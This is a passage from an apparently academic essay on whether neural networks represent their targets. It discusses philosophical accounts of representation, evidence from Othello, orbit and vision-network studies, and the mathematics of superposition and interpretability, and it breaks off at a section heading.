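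In 2023 Emily Sullivan accepted that neural networks are very unlike their targets but argued that this does not prevent them from representing those targets. Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation is also very unlike a real city, since moving costs nothing and there is no institutional racism. Scientists still learn from such extremely simple and unrealistic models, which they call toy models.

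Sullivan explains this with an account of representation from the philosopher James Nguyen. On his account, a model represents its target if a suitable key translates facts about the model into true claims about the target, even if the two don't resemble each other. For example, a viewer who knows that a photograph's colours are inverted can learn as much from it as from the original. Segregation is inevitable on Schelling's board, but the key has to translate this into the weaker claim that a city is susceptible to segregation if its residents have a mild preference about their neighbours' race.

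She applies this to a network from 2017 that classified skin lesions from images resized to 299 by 299 pixels. Resizing makes an image less like the skin, but users who know about it can allow for it. Interpreting the network's inner workings requires a two-step key. First, an interpretability method translates the weights, which need not represent anything individually, into features that people understand, such as differences in pigment. The second step goes from "these features led the network to answer melanoma" to "these features may be signs of melanoma".

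For readers who reject Nguyen's account, Sullivan proposes asking whether a network's simplifications fail, instead of how closely the network resembles its target. For example, a fully connected network treats its inputs as causally independent, but the early signs of a disease may well influence each other. Sullivan leaves open what counts as failure, so scientists cannot yet use her proposal as a test.

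Duede also concludes that deep networks represent their targets only in the way that highly idealised models do. He compares them with lattice gas models, which physicists have used to reproduce the large-scale flow of fluids on a grid in discrete time steps. Treating the grid as the physical structure of a fluid would be a serious mistake.

The key is the weak point in Sullivan's comparison. Schelling knew what his pieces stood for before he moved them, and anyone who knows how a photograph was inverted can reverse the process. For a network, researchers have to get the key from an interpretability method, which is itself a simplified model and may be wrong. Sullivan grants that in some cases nobody may know the key. Her argument therefore gives stronger support to the claim that a network could represent its target than to the claim that it already does. Sullivan (2019) had also argued,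 in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, that the main obstacle to understanding is missing evidence for the link between model and phenomenon rather than complexity.

### Kieval's answer: put theory into the architecture

Kieval answered Sullivan in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026). He agrees with her that interpretation is important but thinks she is wrong to credit the users of networks with making what the philosopher Michael Weisberg calls an assignment. Scientists who use a toy model make one when they divide the model into parts and have some shared understanding of which feature of the target each part stands for. People can build, test and use a deep network without an assignment, because they only have to enter the data and read off the answer.

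If representation requires a matching relation that users establish in this way, ordinary deep networks don't represent their targets. But some philosophers hold deflationary accounts, on which representation consists only in the practices that justify using a model to draw conclusions about its target. Kieval examines one such account, by Khalifa, Millson and Risjord, which has five requirements. This section applies them to the flood network.

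| Requirement | What it demands | In the flood network |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | A way to get a claim out of the model | The network calculates a river level |
| Characterisation | An interpretation of the model's elements, based on knowledge of the target | Missing for the hidden units |
| Relevance | Reason to think that the interpreted model can answer the question | Choices about architecture and data processing |
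| Measurement | Justified measurements and values | Choices of rain gauges and input variables |
| No defeaters | No facts that refute or undercut the conclusion | A new dam upstream could be one |

A deflationist could drop the requirement of characterisation and count any practice of drawing conclusions about one thing from another as representation. Kieval reasonably worries that this would make representation trivial. People can use a knee that aches before rain to forecast the weather, but few would call the knee a scientific model of the atmosphere.

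Kieval's solution is to look at how scientists design a network before they train it. AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, contains attention functions, which control how much different parts of the data affect each other. He reports that these functions require the estimated distances between amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, to obey the triangle inequality. If amino acid P is 5 units from Q, and Q is 4 units from R, then P cannot be more than 9 units from R. A generic network that estimated each distance separately might output 12 for the distance from P to R, which is physically impossible.

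Nobody has said what AlphaFold2's hidden units stand for, but its designers used what they knew about proteins to restrict what it could learn. Kieval calls this indirect characterisation. It gives scientists some reason, though not a conclusive one, to expect the learned patterns to reflect real structure in proteins rather than accidents of the data. He thinks this is enough for a network to count as a scientific representation in the deflationary sense.

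Designers can also build in a symmetry they already know about, such as the fact that a mole is the same mole on either side of a photograph. Many image networks do this by applying the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. For example, the weights −1 and 1 subtract each pixel from the one to its right. On the row 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 they give 0, 5, 0, 0, where the 5 marks the edge. If the picture shifts one place to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 and the result is 0, 0, 5, 0. The response moves with the edge, so the network doesn't have to learn what an edge looks like in each position.

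It is hard to say whether the constraints built into image networks express a theory about the target or are just good engineering. Greif lists restricted connections among the features that separate deep networks from models of the brain, but image networks have them too. Kieval isn't quite consistent about which networks represent. He writes that networks represent only if their makers build in theoretically informed constraints, but also that generic networks offer weaker warrant. The second claim, which sounds like a difference of degree, is easier to defend.

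The triangle inequality also puts only a loose limit on the distances between amino acids. Distances of 5, 4 and 8 satisfy it, and so do 5, 4 and 3, though at most one set can be right for a given trio in a given shape. It holds for any three towns too, and it doesn't explain why a protein folds. The constraint is a reason to trust the network's answers, but good test results are also a reason to trust a generic network. Kieval needs to explain why trust based on theory turns a predictor into a representation when trust based on tests does not. His best reply is probably that geometry also holds for proteins unlike any in the tests.

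### Could researchers assign the parts after training?

If networks lack assignments, researchers might supply them later with probes and interventions. Kieval doubts that this is enough. These methods can show that a network uses information about some feature of the target, but he says this mainly explains the network and does not necessarily give people a representation they can use to reason about the target.

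Duede discusses a network that researchers trained to predict the formation enthalpy of materials, which is the heat absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements. The first layer's activations grouped elements by their place in the periodic table, and later layers seemed to reflect interactions between elements. The researchers took this as evidence that networks can learn essential knowledge of the field. Duede argues that they moved too quickly, because each layer only transforms the one before it and so represents at most that layer, in the way that a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting and not the orchard.

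The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because a photograph of an accurate painting can still show how many trees were in the scene. Duede accepts that information can survive like this but says that networks do not guarantee it, since imperceptible changes to an image can completely change a network's answer. That is a good reason to check each case, but a network may still preserve the information.

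Researchers can also make an assignment after the model exists. Nobody designed tree rings, yet researchers use them to study past droughts because they have compared ring widths with rainfall records and know that many trees grow less in dry years. Kieval himself sets aside the networks that neuroscientists use as models of vision, whose layers researchers do compare with stages of processing in the brain. So the missing assignments seem to reflect current practice more than a permanent barrier.

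A discovered feature would still need a lot of supporting evidence. Suppose researchers find a direction in the flood network's activations that tracks soil moisture. Changing the activations along that direction could show that the forecast depends on it. The researchers would then have to measure the soil, including in places and seasons outside the training data, to check whether the direction still tracks moisture there. They would also have to find out how the network combines this feature with rainfall. Heavy rain usually raises a river more when the ground is already wet. If it raised the forecast by the same amount on wet and dry ground, "soil moisture" might still be the right label, but a hydrologist who reasoned from the network would be wrong about how the river responds to rain.

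## Whether a network's internal structure resembles what it models

Finding a direction in a flood network's activations that represents soil moisture would let people label that one direction. Some philosophers and scientists have looked for a whole pattern of relations inside a network that matches a pattern of relations in the world. A network with such a pattern would resemble Phillips's hydraulic machine in this respect, even though nobody designed it that way.

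### The claim that neural networks are analogue computers

The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie think that networks succeed because their internal structure resembles what they model. In *How do connectionist networks compute?* (2006), they define computation as a causal process whose course depends on what its representations are about. A digital computer uses symbols that do not resemble what they stand for, and follows rules designed to respect the symbols' meanings. An analogue computer uses parts that resemble what they represent, either physically or in structure. On this account, a network that computes by resembling its target is an analogue computer.

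They mean that relations within the model resemble relations within the thing it models. A thermometer's mercury column is taller on warmer days, though mercury has nothing obvious in common with the weather.

O'Brien and Opie's main example is a network that sorts colours. Its input is a reflectance spectrum, which is 61 measurements of how much light a surface reflects, taken every 5 nanometres from 400 to 700. The network has three hidden units and picks one of five colour names. O'Brien and Opie trained 20 of these networks to nearly perfect accuracy, then correlated the weights into the hidden layer for every pair of networks. The 190 correlations averaged zero, so networks that did the same job equally well had no simple similarity in their weights.

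They then trained simpler networks on about 25 red, 25 green and 25 blue spectra, and considered all the weights into one hidden unit together. In a typical network, a plot of the 61 weights into one hidden unit had much the same shape as the average red spectrum, so the weights together formed a template for red, although no single weight stood for it. The weights into the other two units looked like the average green and blue spectra.

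A template is useful because a unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose there are only three wavelengths, short, medium and long, and a unit gives them weights of 0, 1 and 3. A reddish surface that reflects 1, 2 and 6 produces a sum of 0 + 2 + 18 = 20, while a bluish surface that reflects 6, 2 and 1 produces 0 + 2 + 3 = 5. The closer a spectrum's shape is to the template, the larger the sum tends to be.

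O'Brien and Opie were answering the philosopher William Ramsey, who had argued in 1997 that treating weights as representations explains nothing. A network spreads everything it has learned across all its weights, he said, so nobody can say which step any one of them governs. The templates are a good answer for this network. But it had as many hidden units as colours, and those units received the spectra directly, which makes templates easy to form and recognise. A unit deep inside a modern network receives the activations of other units, so there is no average spectrum to compare its weights with. O'Brien and Opie believe their account applies to such networks generally, but a few networks with three hidden units can't establish that.

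### What is left of the claim on a digital chip

An analogue representation doesn't have to be continuous, though many people take "analogue" to mean that. *Analog Computation and Representation* (Maley, 2020) shows this with the machines that engineers called analogue computers in the middle of the twentieth century. Some had components that jumped from one voltage to another, such as from 9.6 volts to 7.5 and then to 2.1. These were analogue because a lower voltage represented a lower number. A watch with a ticking second hand is also analogue, because a larger angle means that more of the minute has passed, even though the hand moves in steps.

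On Maley's account, a representation is analogue if the physical quantity doing the representing consistently rises, or consistently falls, as the quantity it represents increases. Changes too small for the device to register don't count.

Digital representation works differently. In binary, nine is 1001, which a computer might store in four circuit elements at 5, 0, 0 and 5 volts. Ten is 1010, or 5, 0, 5 and 0 volts. The number has gone up, but one voltage has risen, one has fallen and two have stayed the same.

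O'Brien and Opie base the resemblance on physical relations among the weights, meaning their relative sizes. *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) notes an awkward fact for this view, which is that people usually simulate neural networks on digital computers. In a digital machine, those sizes exist only in code. If a redder surface raises the activation of the unit with the red template from 9 to 10, no voltage in the chip has to rise with it. A laptop running their colour network therefore only simulates an analogue computer, just as a program can simulate the Phillips machine without containing any water. A chip that stored each weight as an electrical conductance could be an analogue computer in the full sense.

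The relations among the numbers stay the same when the network is moved to a digital chip, and they may still match relations in the target. Researchers can test for this match without knowing what hardware the network runs on. Maley's account does not provide such a test, because it only distinguishes analogue representations from other kinds once something is already known to be a representation.

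### Comparing distances when units cannot be matched

Researchers can rarely compare two networks unit by unit, because the networks may have different numbers of units and the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. They can instead compare the distances between activation patterns. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) addressed this problem early on in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, and they also designed the colour task that O'Brien and Opie borrowed.

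Suppose a layer with two units has activations (1, 2) for a picture of a cat, (2, 2) for a dog and (6, 5) for a lorry. The cat and the lorry differ by 5 on the first unit and 3 on the second, so the distance between them is the square root of 25 + 9, or about 5.8. Swapping the two units changes the patterns for the cat and the lorry but leaves all the distances the same.

| Pair | Patterns | Patterns after the swap | Distance in both cases |
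|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | (1, 2) and (2, 2) | (2, 1) and (2, 2) | 1 |
| Cat and lorry | (1, 2) and (6, 5) | (2, 1) and (5, 6) | 5.8 |
| Dog and lorry | (2, 2) and (6, 5) | (2, 2) and (5, 6) | 5 |

In a second network, with a hundred units, the same three distances might be 2, 11 and 10. Nobody could pair its units with the two in the first network, but the two sets of distances would have a correlation of 0.998. The same method can compare a network with a brain, or with people's judgements of how similar things are.

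A high correlation on a few items is weak evidence of similar structure. Swapping the cat and dog labels in one of two identical networks would still leave a correlation of about 0.95. Distances also depend on how the units are scaled. If the units use ReLU, multiplying the second unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change the network's output. But the three distances become 1, 30.4 and 30.3, which makes the cat and the dog look far more alike, relative to the lorry, than before.

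Townsend extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to many more networks, in a thesis that Opie supervised. Networks trained to sort colours arranged them similarly even when the networks' designs differed, and these arrangements matched human judgements about colour. Networks trained to recognise faces sometimes differed in which categories of face they placed close together, and their arrangements did not always reflect what people would call facial similarity. A likely reason is that colours have a natural order, with orange between red and yellow, while a network can learn to tell people apart without putting them in any particular order.

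### Do different networks converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They argued partly that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, so a network that has to perform more tasks has fewer suitable representations to learn.

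To test this, they took a set of items, found each item's ten nearest neighbours in one network, and counted how many of these were also among its ten nearest neighbours in another. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks agreed more with each other than the weaker ones did. They also used captioned pictures to compare vision networks with language models. Better language models agreed more with the vision networks. The highest score was only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means that all the neighbours are the same, but this is well above the score of around 0.01 expected by chance with about a thousand items.

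*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reported that some measures of similarity rise simply because networks get wider or deeper. After correcting for this, the paper found that most of the convergence disappeared on measures that compare the overall shape of the representations. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. In the small example, two networks would both place the cat nearest the dog but would not match in how much closer it is to the dog than to the lorry.

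Agreement between networks is also only indirect evidence that they resemble the world, because networks that learn from similar material can pick up the same mistakes. Comparing a network with a target whose structure people already know is more informative.

### A board inside a network that saw only moves

Othello is a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves, including about 20 million artificial games. The network never received a board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

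Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong. More flexible probes got only 1.7% wrong, compared with 26.2% when they were trained on a network with random weights. Li and colleagues also changed the activations so that the probes would read a different board. The network's predicted moves generally changed to fit the new board, so the network does use this information to predict moves.

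Linear probes did badly because researchers had labelled the discs "black" and "white". Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the probes worked well if they labelled the discs "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "theirs" on White's. The network's representation of the board was fairly simple, but the first choice of labels had made it look complicated.

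### Planets without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting suns, a system physicists understand very well. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen.

Accurate predictions do not require knowledge of forces. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions in the seventeenth century because he had worked out that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, so that the pull on a planet twice as far from its sun is a quarter as strong. His law also applies to problems unrelated to predicting orbits.

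To see whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small set of examples in which the correct output was the force on a planet. A network that already organised its predictions around masses and distances should need only a few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The researchers then used a program to search for a formula that fit the predicted forces. The laws of gravity it found made no physical sense and changed depending on which solar systems the researchers used.

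Their general test works in the same way and does not require anyone to look inside the network. In Othello, two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers give each board a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network on a few examples. They then check two things:

- How often does the network give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board? A network that tracks the board should always do so.
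- How often does it give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards? Because the labels are random, a network that tracks the board should do so about half the time.

Both checks are necessary, since a network that output 1 every time would pass the first and fail the second. Vafa and colleagues found that their Othello networks tended to group sequences by which moves were legal next rather than by the board itself. This is compatible with what Li and colleagues found, because a network can use information about the board to work out the legal moves and still rely mostly on the legal moves when it learns something new. But finding a representation of the board inside a network doesn't guarantee that the network will use it for other tasks.

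Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure with orbits to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. The network started with an unrelated set of random numbers for every bin, so it had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from the trained network's representations of the bins, they got an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. Even with that score, a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Such imprecise positions make it hard for the network to learn a law that depends on the distance between objects.

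They also measured the effect of the bins on simple wave data, in networks small enough to train many times. If D is the amount of data and V the number of bins, the error in the network's map of positions followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data cuts it by about 55%. Each time the number of bins doubles, it therefore takes more than twice the data to keep the error the same.

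Liu and colleagues then gave networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. A network given a long record of past positions learned to continue ellipses, as Kepler had. The researchers report that when it was given only the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newton's forces.

The length of the record matters because predicting motion with Newton's law takes very little history. Over a short enough interval, an object repeats its last step with a small change due to the force on it. If it moved 5 units in the last step and gravity takes off 1 unit per step, it will move 4 units next. A network given only two or three positions can't reliably fit an ellipse to them, but it can learn this rule.

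Not every network that predicts orbits fails in the way Vafa and colleagues found. However, Liu and colleagues shortened the record because they already knew what Newton's law looks like, much as Kieval's example of AlphaFold2 relied on what its designers knew about geometry. Scientists studying something new would not know which restriction to choose. Two networks could also predict orbits about equally well, one by continuing ellipses and the other by using forces, and scientists might never be able to tell which was which from the predictions alone.

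### Networks as models of the visual system

It is harder to tell whether a network resembles the brain than whether it resembles a game or a solar system, because nobody has a complete account of the brain's structure to compare with the network's. In a well-known 2016 study, Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues showed 118 pictures of objects to 15 people while recording their brain activity with two methods, one good at locating activity and the other at timing it. For each of the 6,903 possible pairs of pictures, they calculated how much the brain's responses differed, and did the same for each layer of an eight-layer network trained to recognise objects. The network's early layers were most like the brain's first responses and the first visual areas, while its later layers were more like responses that came later and further along the visual pathway.

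Networks can also predict how individual neurons will respond to new images. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, cites 2019 work in which a network did this much better than traditional models of vision.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected in 2022 that such results had persuaded people too easily. In ordinary photographs, cats have both a cat's shape and a cat's fur. A brain that relied on shape and a network that relied on texture would both put two cats close together and a lorry far away, so their distances would agree even though they used different information. In experiments that separate shape from texture, for example with a picture of a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, people tend to answer "cat", while many networks of the time tended to answer "elephant".

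Later networks do better on this test. Dehghani and colleagues reported in 2023 that a vision network with 22 billion parameters followed shape in 87% of such conflicts, compared with about 96% for people. The general objection still stands, since a network could prefer shapes for reasons unrelated to how people see.

Sexton and Love tested the match between layers and brain areas more directly in 2022. They replaced the activity of one layer of a network with brain activity and checked whether the network could still recognise objects. Colaço and colleagues report that even activity from early visual areas worked only when it was fed into a late layer. If Cichy's ordering reflected a shared sequence of steps, that activity should have worked best in early layers.

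Colaço and colleagues think the question of whether networks explain vision is badly posed, and they offer five guidelines for improving it rather than an answer. Researchers should define explanation, say which aspect of vision they want to explain, and say which features of the model they attribute to the brain. They should also ask how much a model explains instead of whether it explains everything, and specify what has to be intelligible and to whom.

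The guideline about attributing features is the most useful here because it shows which evidence counts against which claim. No one believes that a network has as many units as the visual system has neurons, so a mismatch in number is irrelevant. A preference for texture counts against the claim that a network categorises objects as people do, but not necessarily against the claim that its layers follow the same order as the brain's visual areas. Sexton and Love's result counts against the claim about order.

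### Does better prediction come at the cost of understanding?

Even a network that closely matched the brain might be no easier to understand than the brain. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) argues that neuroscientists face a trade-off between prediction and understanding, and illustrates it with programs that work out an intended arm movement from the activity of neurons.

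A 1986 method for predicting movement from neurons' firing assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires more when the intended movement is closer to it. The method adds up the preferred directions, weighting each by how much its neuron fires above its normal rate. If a neuron that prefers "right" fires 3 units above its normal rate and one that prefers "up" fires 4 above, the predicted movement points up and to the right, at about 53 degrees above the horizontal. People can see without calculating that more firing from the second neuron would tilt the predicted movement upwards. Researchers used the method for almost three decades, though they now think some of its assumptions are false. Neural networks decode movements more accurately but are harder to reason about.

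In the published version of her argument, from 2021, Chirimuuta says that models of neural systems are "either very intelligible, or predictively accurate, but not both", a line Crook and Kästner quote in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*. Her reason is that a network's equations, even if someone wrote them all out, would have too many interacting terms for a scientist to get a feel for them.

Crook and Kästner agree that a simple model is easier to understand, but they object that scientists want to understand the brain, and a model is only a means to that end. In their example, five factors produce some behaviour. Bob's model adds up two predictors. He understands it perfectly, but it predicts badly. Alice's model has a predictor for each of the five factors. She makes mistakes with the multipliers and always leaves out the fifth factor, but her predictions are still better than Bob's. Crook and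 Kästner conclude that Alice understands the behaviour better than Bob does, although she understands her model less well.

The example shows that someone can understand a model or its target without understanding the other. It is less informative about neural networks, because each of Alice's predictors approximates a known factor. If the third factor changes, she knows which part of her model to look at. A neural network's hidden units are not matched to known factors in advance. Someone who could run Alice's model without knowing what its parts stood for would get her predictions but very little of her understanding.

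Crook and Kästner have a better example in a 2022 study of working memory by Kozachkov and colleagues. The researchers trained some networks with a mechanism that briefly changes the strength of connections after use, and others without it. Both kinds could hold information despite distractions, but those with the mechanism coped better with losing connections, and their activity was more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. This gives neuroscientists a reason to think that the mechanism plays a part in working memory. The evidence comes from a part of the network that people had designed and could switch on or off, so they did not have to interpret any individual units.

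### Why matching distances do not label the units

Comparing distances works because it doesn't depend on identifying individual units, so it also can't show what any one unit represents.

Distances also don't show what a network is about, just as the sums in the small network with units A and B didn't. People know which items the distances belong to because they chose the inputs. In the Othello and orbit studies, they also knew what structure to look for because they already had the rules of the game and Newton's law.

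Without that knowledge, a distance is more like what Hesse called a neutral analogy, a possible likeness that still needs checking. Suppose a network trained on patients' records puts two diseases close together that doctors have always thought unrelated. The diseases might share a cause, or they might only share a hospital that records its patients in an unusual way. The distance gives the doctors a reason to investigate, but to find out which explanation is right, they would have to identify what the network is responding to and then examine the patients.

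## What mathematics says about reading a trained network

Researchers who want to know what a network is responding to must choose whether to examine single weights, single units or patterns across many units. Some mathematical results rule out a few of these choices for almost any network. Others concern how many explanations can fit the same network, and how long a computer might take to find a good one.

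### Why a single weight has no fixed meaning

A ReLU unit with one incoming weight of 2 and one outgoing weight of 3 turns an input of 1 into 2 and adds 6 to the output. If the weights are 4 and 1.5, the unit turns the same input into 4 and still adds 6. The two versions agree on every input, because doubling the sum that enters a ReLU doubles what comes out, and halving the outgoing weight cancels the change. Any other positive factor works the same way, so for every ReLU network there are infinitely many others with different weights and identical outputs, and reordering the units gives more.

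The product of the two weights is 6 in both versions, and the same inputs switch the unit on, so people can still describe the unit in ways that hold for all the equivalent networks. The size of one weight is not meaningful on its own, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

Layers without a ReLU allow much more freedom. Suppose such a layer passes on the numbers 3 and 1, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 1 and adds the results to get 7. Another network could pass on their sum and difference, 4 and 2, and multiply by 1.5 and 0.5, which also gives 7. The two networks agree for every pair of numbers, yet the first number passed on means something different in each. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Toy Models of Superposition* about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use for words. They see no reason to study the individual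 numbers in an embedding, because any reversible mixture of them would work equally well if the following weights undid the mixing. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, which rules out most mixtures and encourages features to line up with units, though it doesn't force them to.

### Directions instead of units

Many researchers therefore look for meaning in directions in the space of activations. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and a layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

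Suppose a layer of the flood network has two units, with wet soil represented by the direction (1, 2) and frost by (2, −1). With a wetness of 3 and a frost of 1, the activations are 3 × (1, 2) + 1 × (2, −1) = (5, 5). Both units are at 5, so neither alone shows the wetness. But a unit in the next layer can recover it with weights of 0.2 and 0.4, because 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 3. Those weights give 0 for frost alone, so frost doesn't affect the result.

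Elhage and colleagues think that networks tend to store features this way because the next layer can pick one out in a single step. They also cite Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, who found that subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives roughly the embedding of "queen".

It is harder to say what should count as a feature. If any function of the input counts, "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties people understand count, the definition excludes any that a network has learned but people have no concept for yet. Elhage and colleagues lean towards a third definition, in which a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably have a unit dedicated to. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because nobody has the larger network to check.

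The word "feature" causes another problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that it sometimes means a direction inside the network and sometimes a property of the input. Philosophers distinguish between a representation's vehicle, which here is the direction, and its content, which is what the direction represents. In the flood network, the direction (1, 2) is a vehicle and wet soil is its content. The mathematics of directions is almost entirely about vehicles. It can show that a network has room for a direction like (1, 2), but not that the direction tracks wet soil rather than, say, the time of year.

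No one has shown that networks store every feature along a straight direction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found exceptions, some of them curved. It also notes that networks contain nonlinear functions, so there is no reason in advance to expect every feature to be linear. In 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed linear representation among the field's core hypotheses, along with superposition.

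### Storing more features than units

Single units often respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same is true of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Some representations also seem to span several layers. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, would explain why the units are so hard to label, because each feature can't have its own unit.

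In a layer of 100 units, at most 100 directions can be at right angles to each other. If the angles only have to be close to right angles, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of units. Features represented by these directions interfere with each other, so when one is present, others look slightly present too. Networks can tolerate this if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Very little text mentions Martin Luther King, for example, so a feature for him would rarely interfere with others.

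Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on a model small enough to analyse completely. It squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list h, then tries to restore the original:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights in which each column is one feature's direction. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, so the model uses the same directions to store features and to restore them. The bias b adds a learned number to each output before the ReLU.

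In a model with two features, a single hidden unit, W = (1, −1) and b = 0, the hidden unit's value h is the first feature minus the second. The model reconstructs the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| Features | h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0 |
| 0, 0.6 | −0.6 | 0, 0.6 |
| 0.8, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0 |
| 0.2, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0 |

One unit stores two features without error as long as they don't appear together, but it fails badly when they do. The inputs in the last two rows leave the unit in the same state, so nobody could tell from that state whether the unit had received a weak version of one feature or strong versions of both.

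Whether superposition reduces the error depends on how often the two features are active together. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are active in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. Without superposition, W = (1, 0) always restores the first feature but loses the second whenever it is active. If active features take values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared error is about 0.0008 with superposition and about 0.017, or 20 times as much, without it. If both features are always active, superposition is worse. With the same weights, its average squared error is 0.33, compared with about 0.08 for a model that stores one feature and always outputs 0.5 for the other.

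The ReLU lets the model benefit from storing more features than it has units. Without it, the input (0.8, 0) would come back as (0.8, −0.8), and the false −0.8 would add as much error as leaving out a feature. Elhage and colleagues note that a version of the model without the ReLU never benefits from storing the extra features.

They then trained the model on five features of differing importance with two hidden units. When the features were always active, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposites like the pair in the table. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, a feature at full strength makes each of its two neighbours appear active at about 0.31. A negative bias can remove these false values, but it also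 lowers the value for the true feature, so the model has to lengthen its directions to compensate.

The same study found that a model's best arrangement could change abruptly once features became rare enough. Elhage and colleagues also trained small models to calculate absolute values while the features were in superposition, which led them to suggest that real networks may act as noisy copies of much larger networks with a unit for every feature. But they built the features into their data, and wrote that it was very unclear which findings would generalise to real networks.

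### What later work adds to the toy model

Much of the later mathematical work uses the same formula. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) sorts the formula's solutions by the effective number of features they represent. If this number is no larger than the number of hidden units, the features' directions can all be at right angles. If it is larger, the representation is partial when some features are missing, as with the four features out of five, and full when none are, as with the pentagon. A network can therefore leave out some features even when it uses superposition, and a researcher who can't find a feature may be looking for one that was left out.

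The regular shapes seem to depend partly on how evenly features occur in the data. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) reports that when all features are equally likely, the learned directions sometimes resemble an equiangular tight frame, a set of directions spread out so that every pair overlaps by the same small amount. Three spokes of a wheel at 120 degrees to each other are an example. When one of three features stored this way is active alone, the network recovers it exactly, because the other two receive −0.5 times its value and the ReLU sets that to 0. When some features are more common than others, only the directions for the common ones form such a pattern. Real-world features differ greatly in frequency, so there is little reason to expect perfect pentagons in a language model.

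*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a measure of how crowded the toy model is. The measure is the sum of the squares of all the weights in W, divided by the number of hidden units. For W = (1, −1) this gives 2, or two features per unit. In a real network, nobody has the table W because the list of features is unknown. Researchers first have to estimate W, for example with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations in terms of a long learned list of features.

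The toy model therefore gives a convincing reason to expect superposition wherever features are rare and units are scarce. It shows how a unit could end up with no single meaning, but it doesn't establish that superposition explains every confusing unit in a real network.

### When several explanations fit

The twin networks have different weights but compute the same function in the same way. A harder problem arises when two explanations describe different computations and both fit the same network. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence can determine its value, and researchers now ask whether evidence can likewise determine which explanation of a network is correct.

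In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether a network has only one explanation, using networks so small that they could list every candidate. The networks had learned simple logical functions such as "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Neither of the two strategies they tried gave a single answer. When they looked for a circuit that reproduced a network's behaviour and then interpreted it, they found that several circuits could do so and that one circuit could have several interpretations. They also started from possible algorithms and searched the network for matching states, but several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit it in several places.

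Suppose a network has two separate groups of units that each compute "exclusive or", and it answers "true" if either group does. Removing either group alone changes no answers. If one researcher finds the first group and another finds the second, each has a circuit that reproduces the network's answers perfectly, but both would be wrong to call their circuit the explanation.

These results assume that an explanation is good enough if it passes the usual tests, which check whether a circuit gives the right outputs and whether interventions have the effects that an algorithm predicts. They also come from tasks with very few possible inputs. "Exclusive or" has only four, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A task with more inputs gives more chances to expose wrong explanations, but a larger network also contains far more candidate explanations, and nobody can list them all.

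### The limits of matching a network to an algorithm

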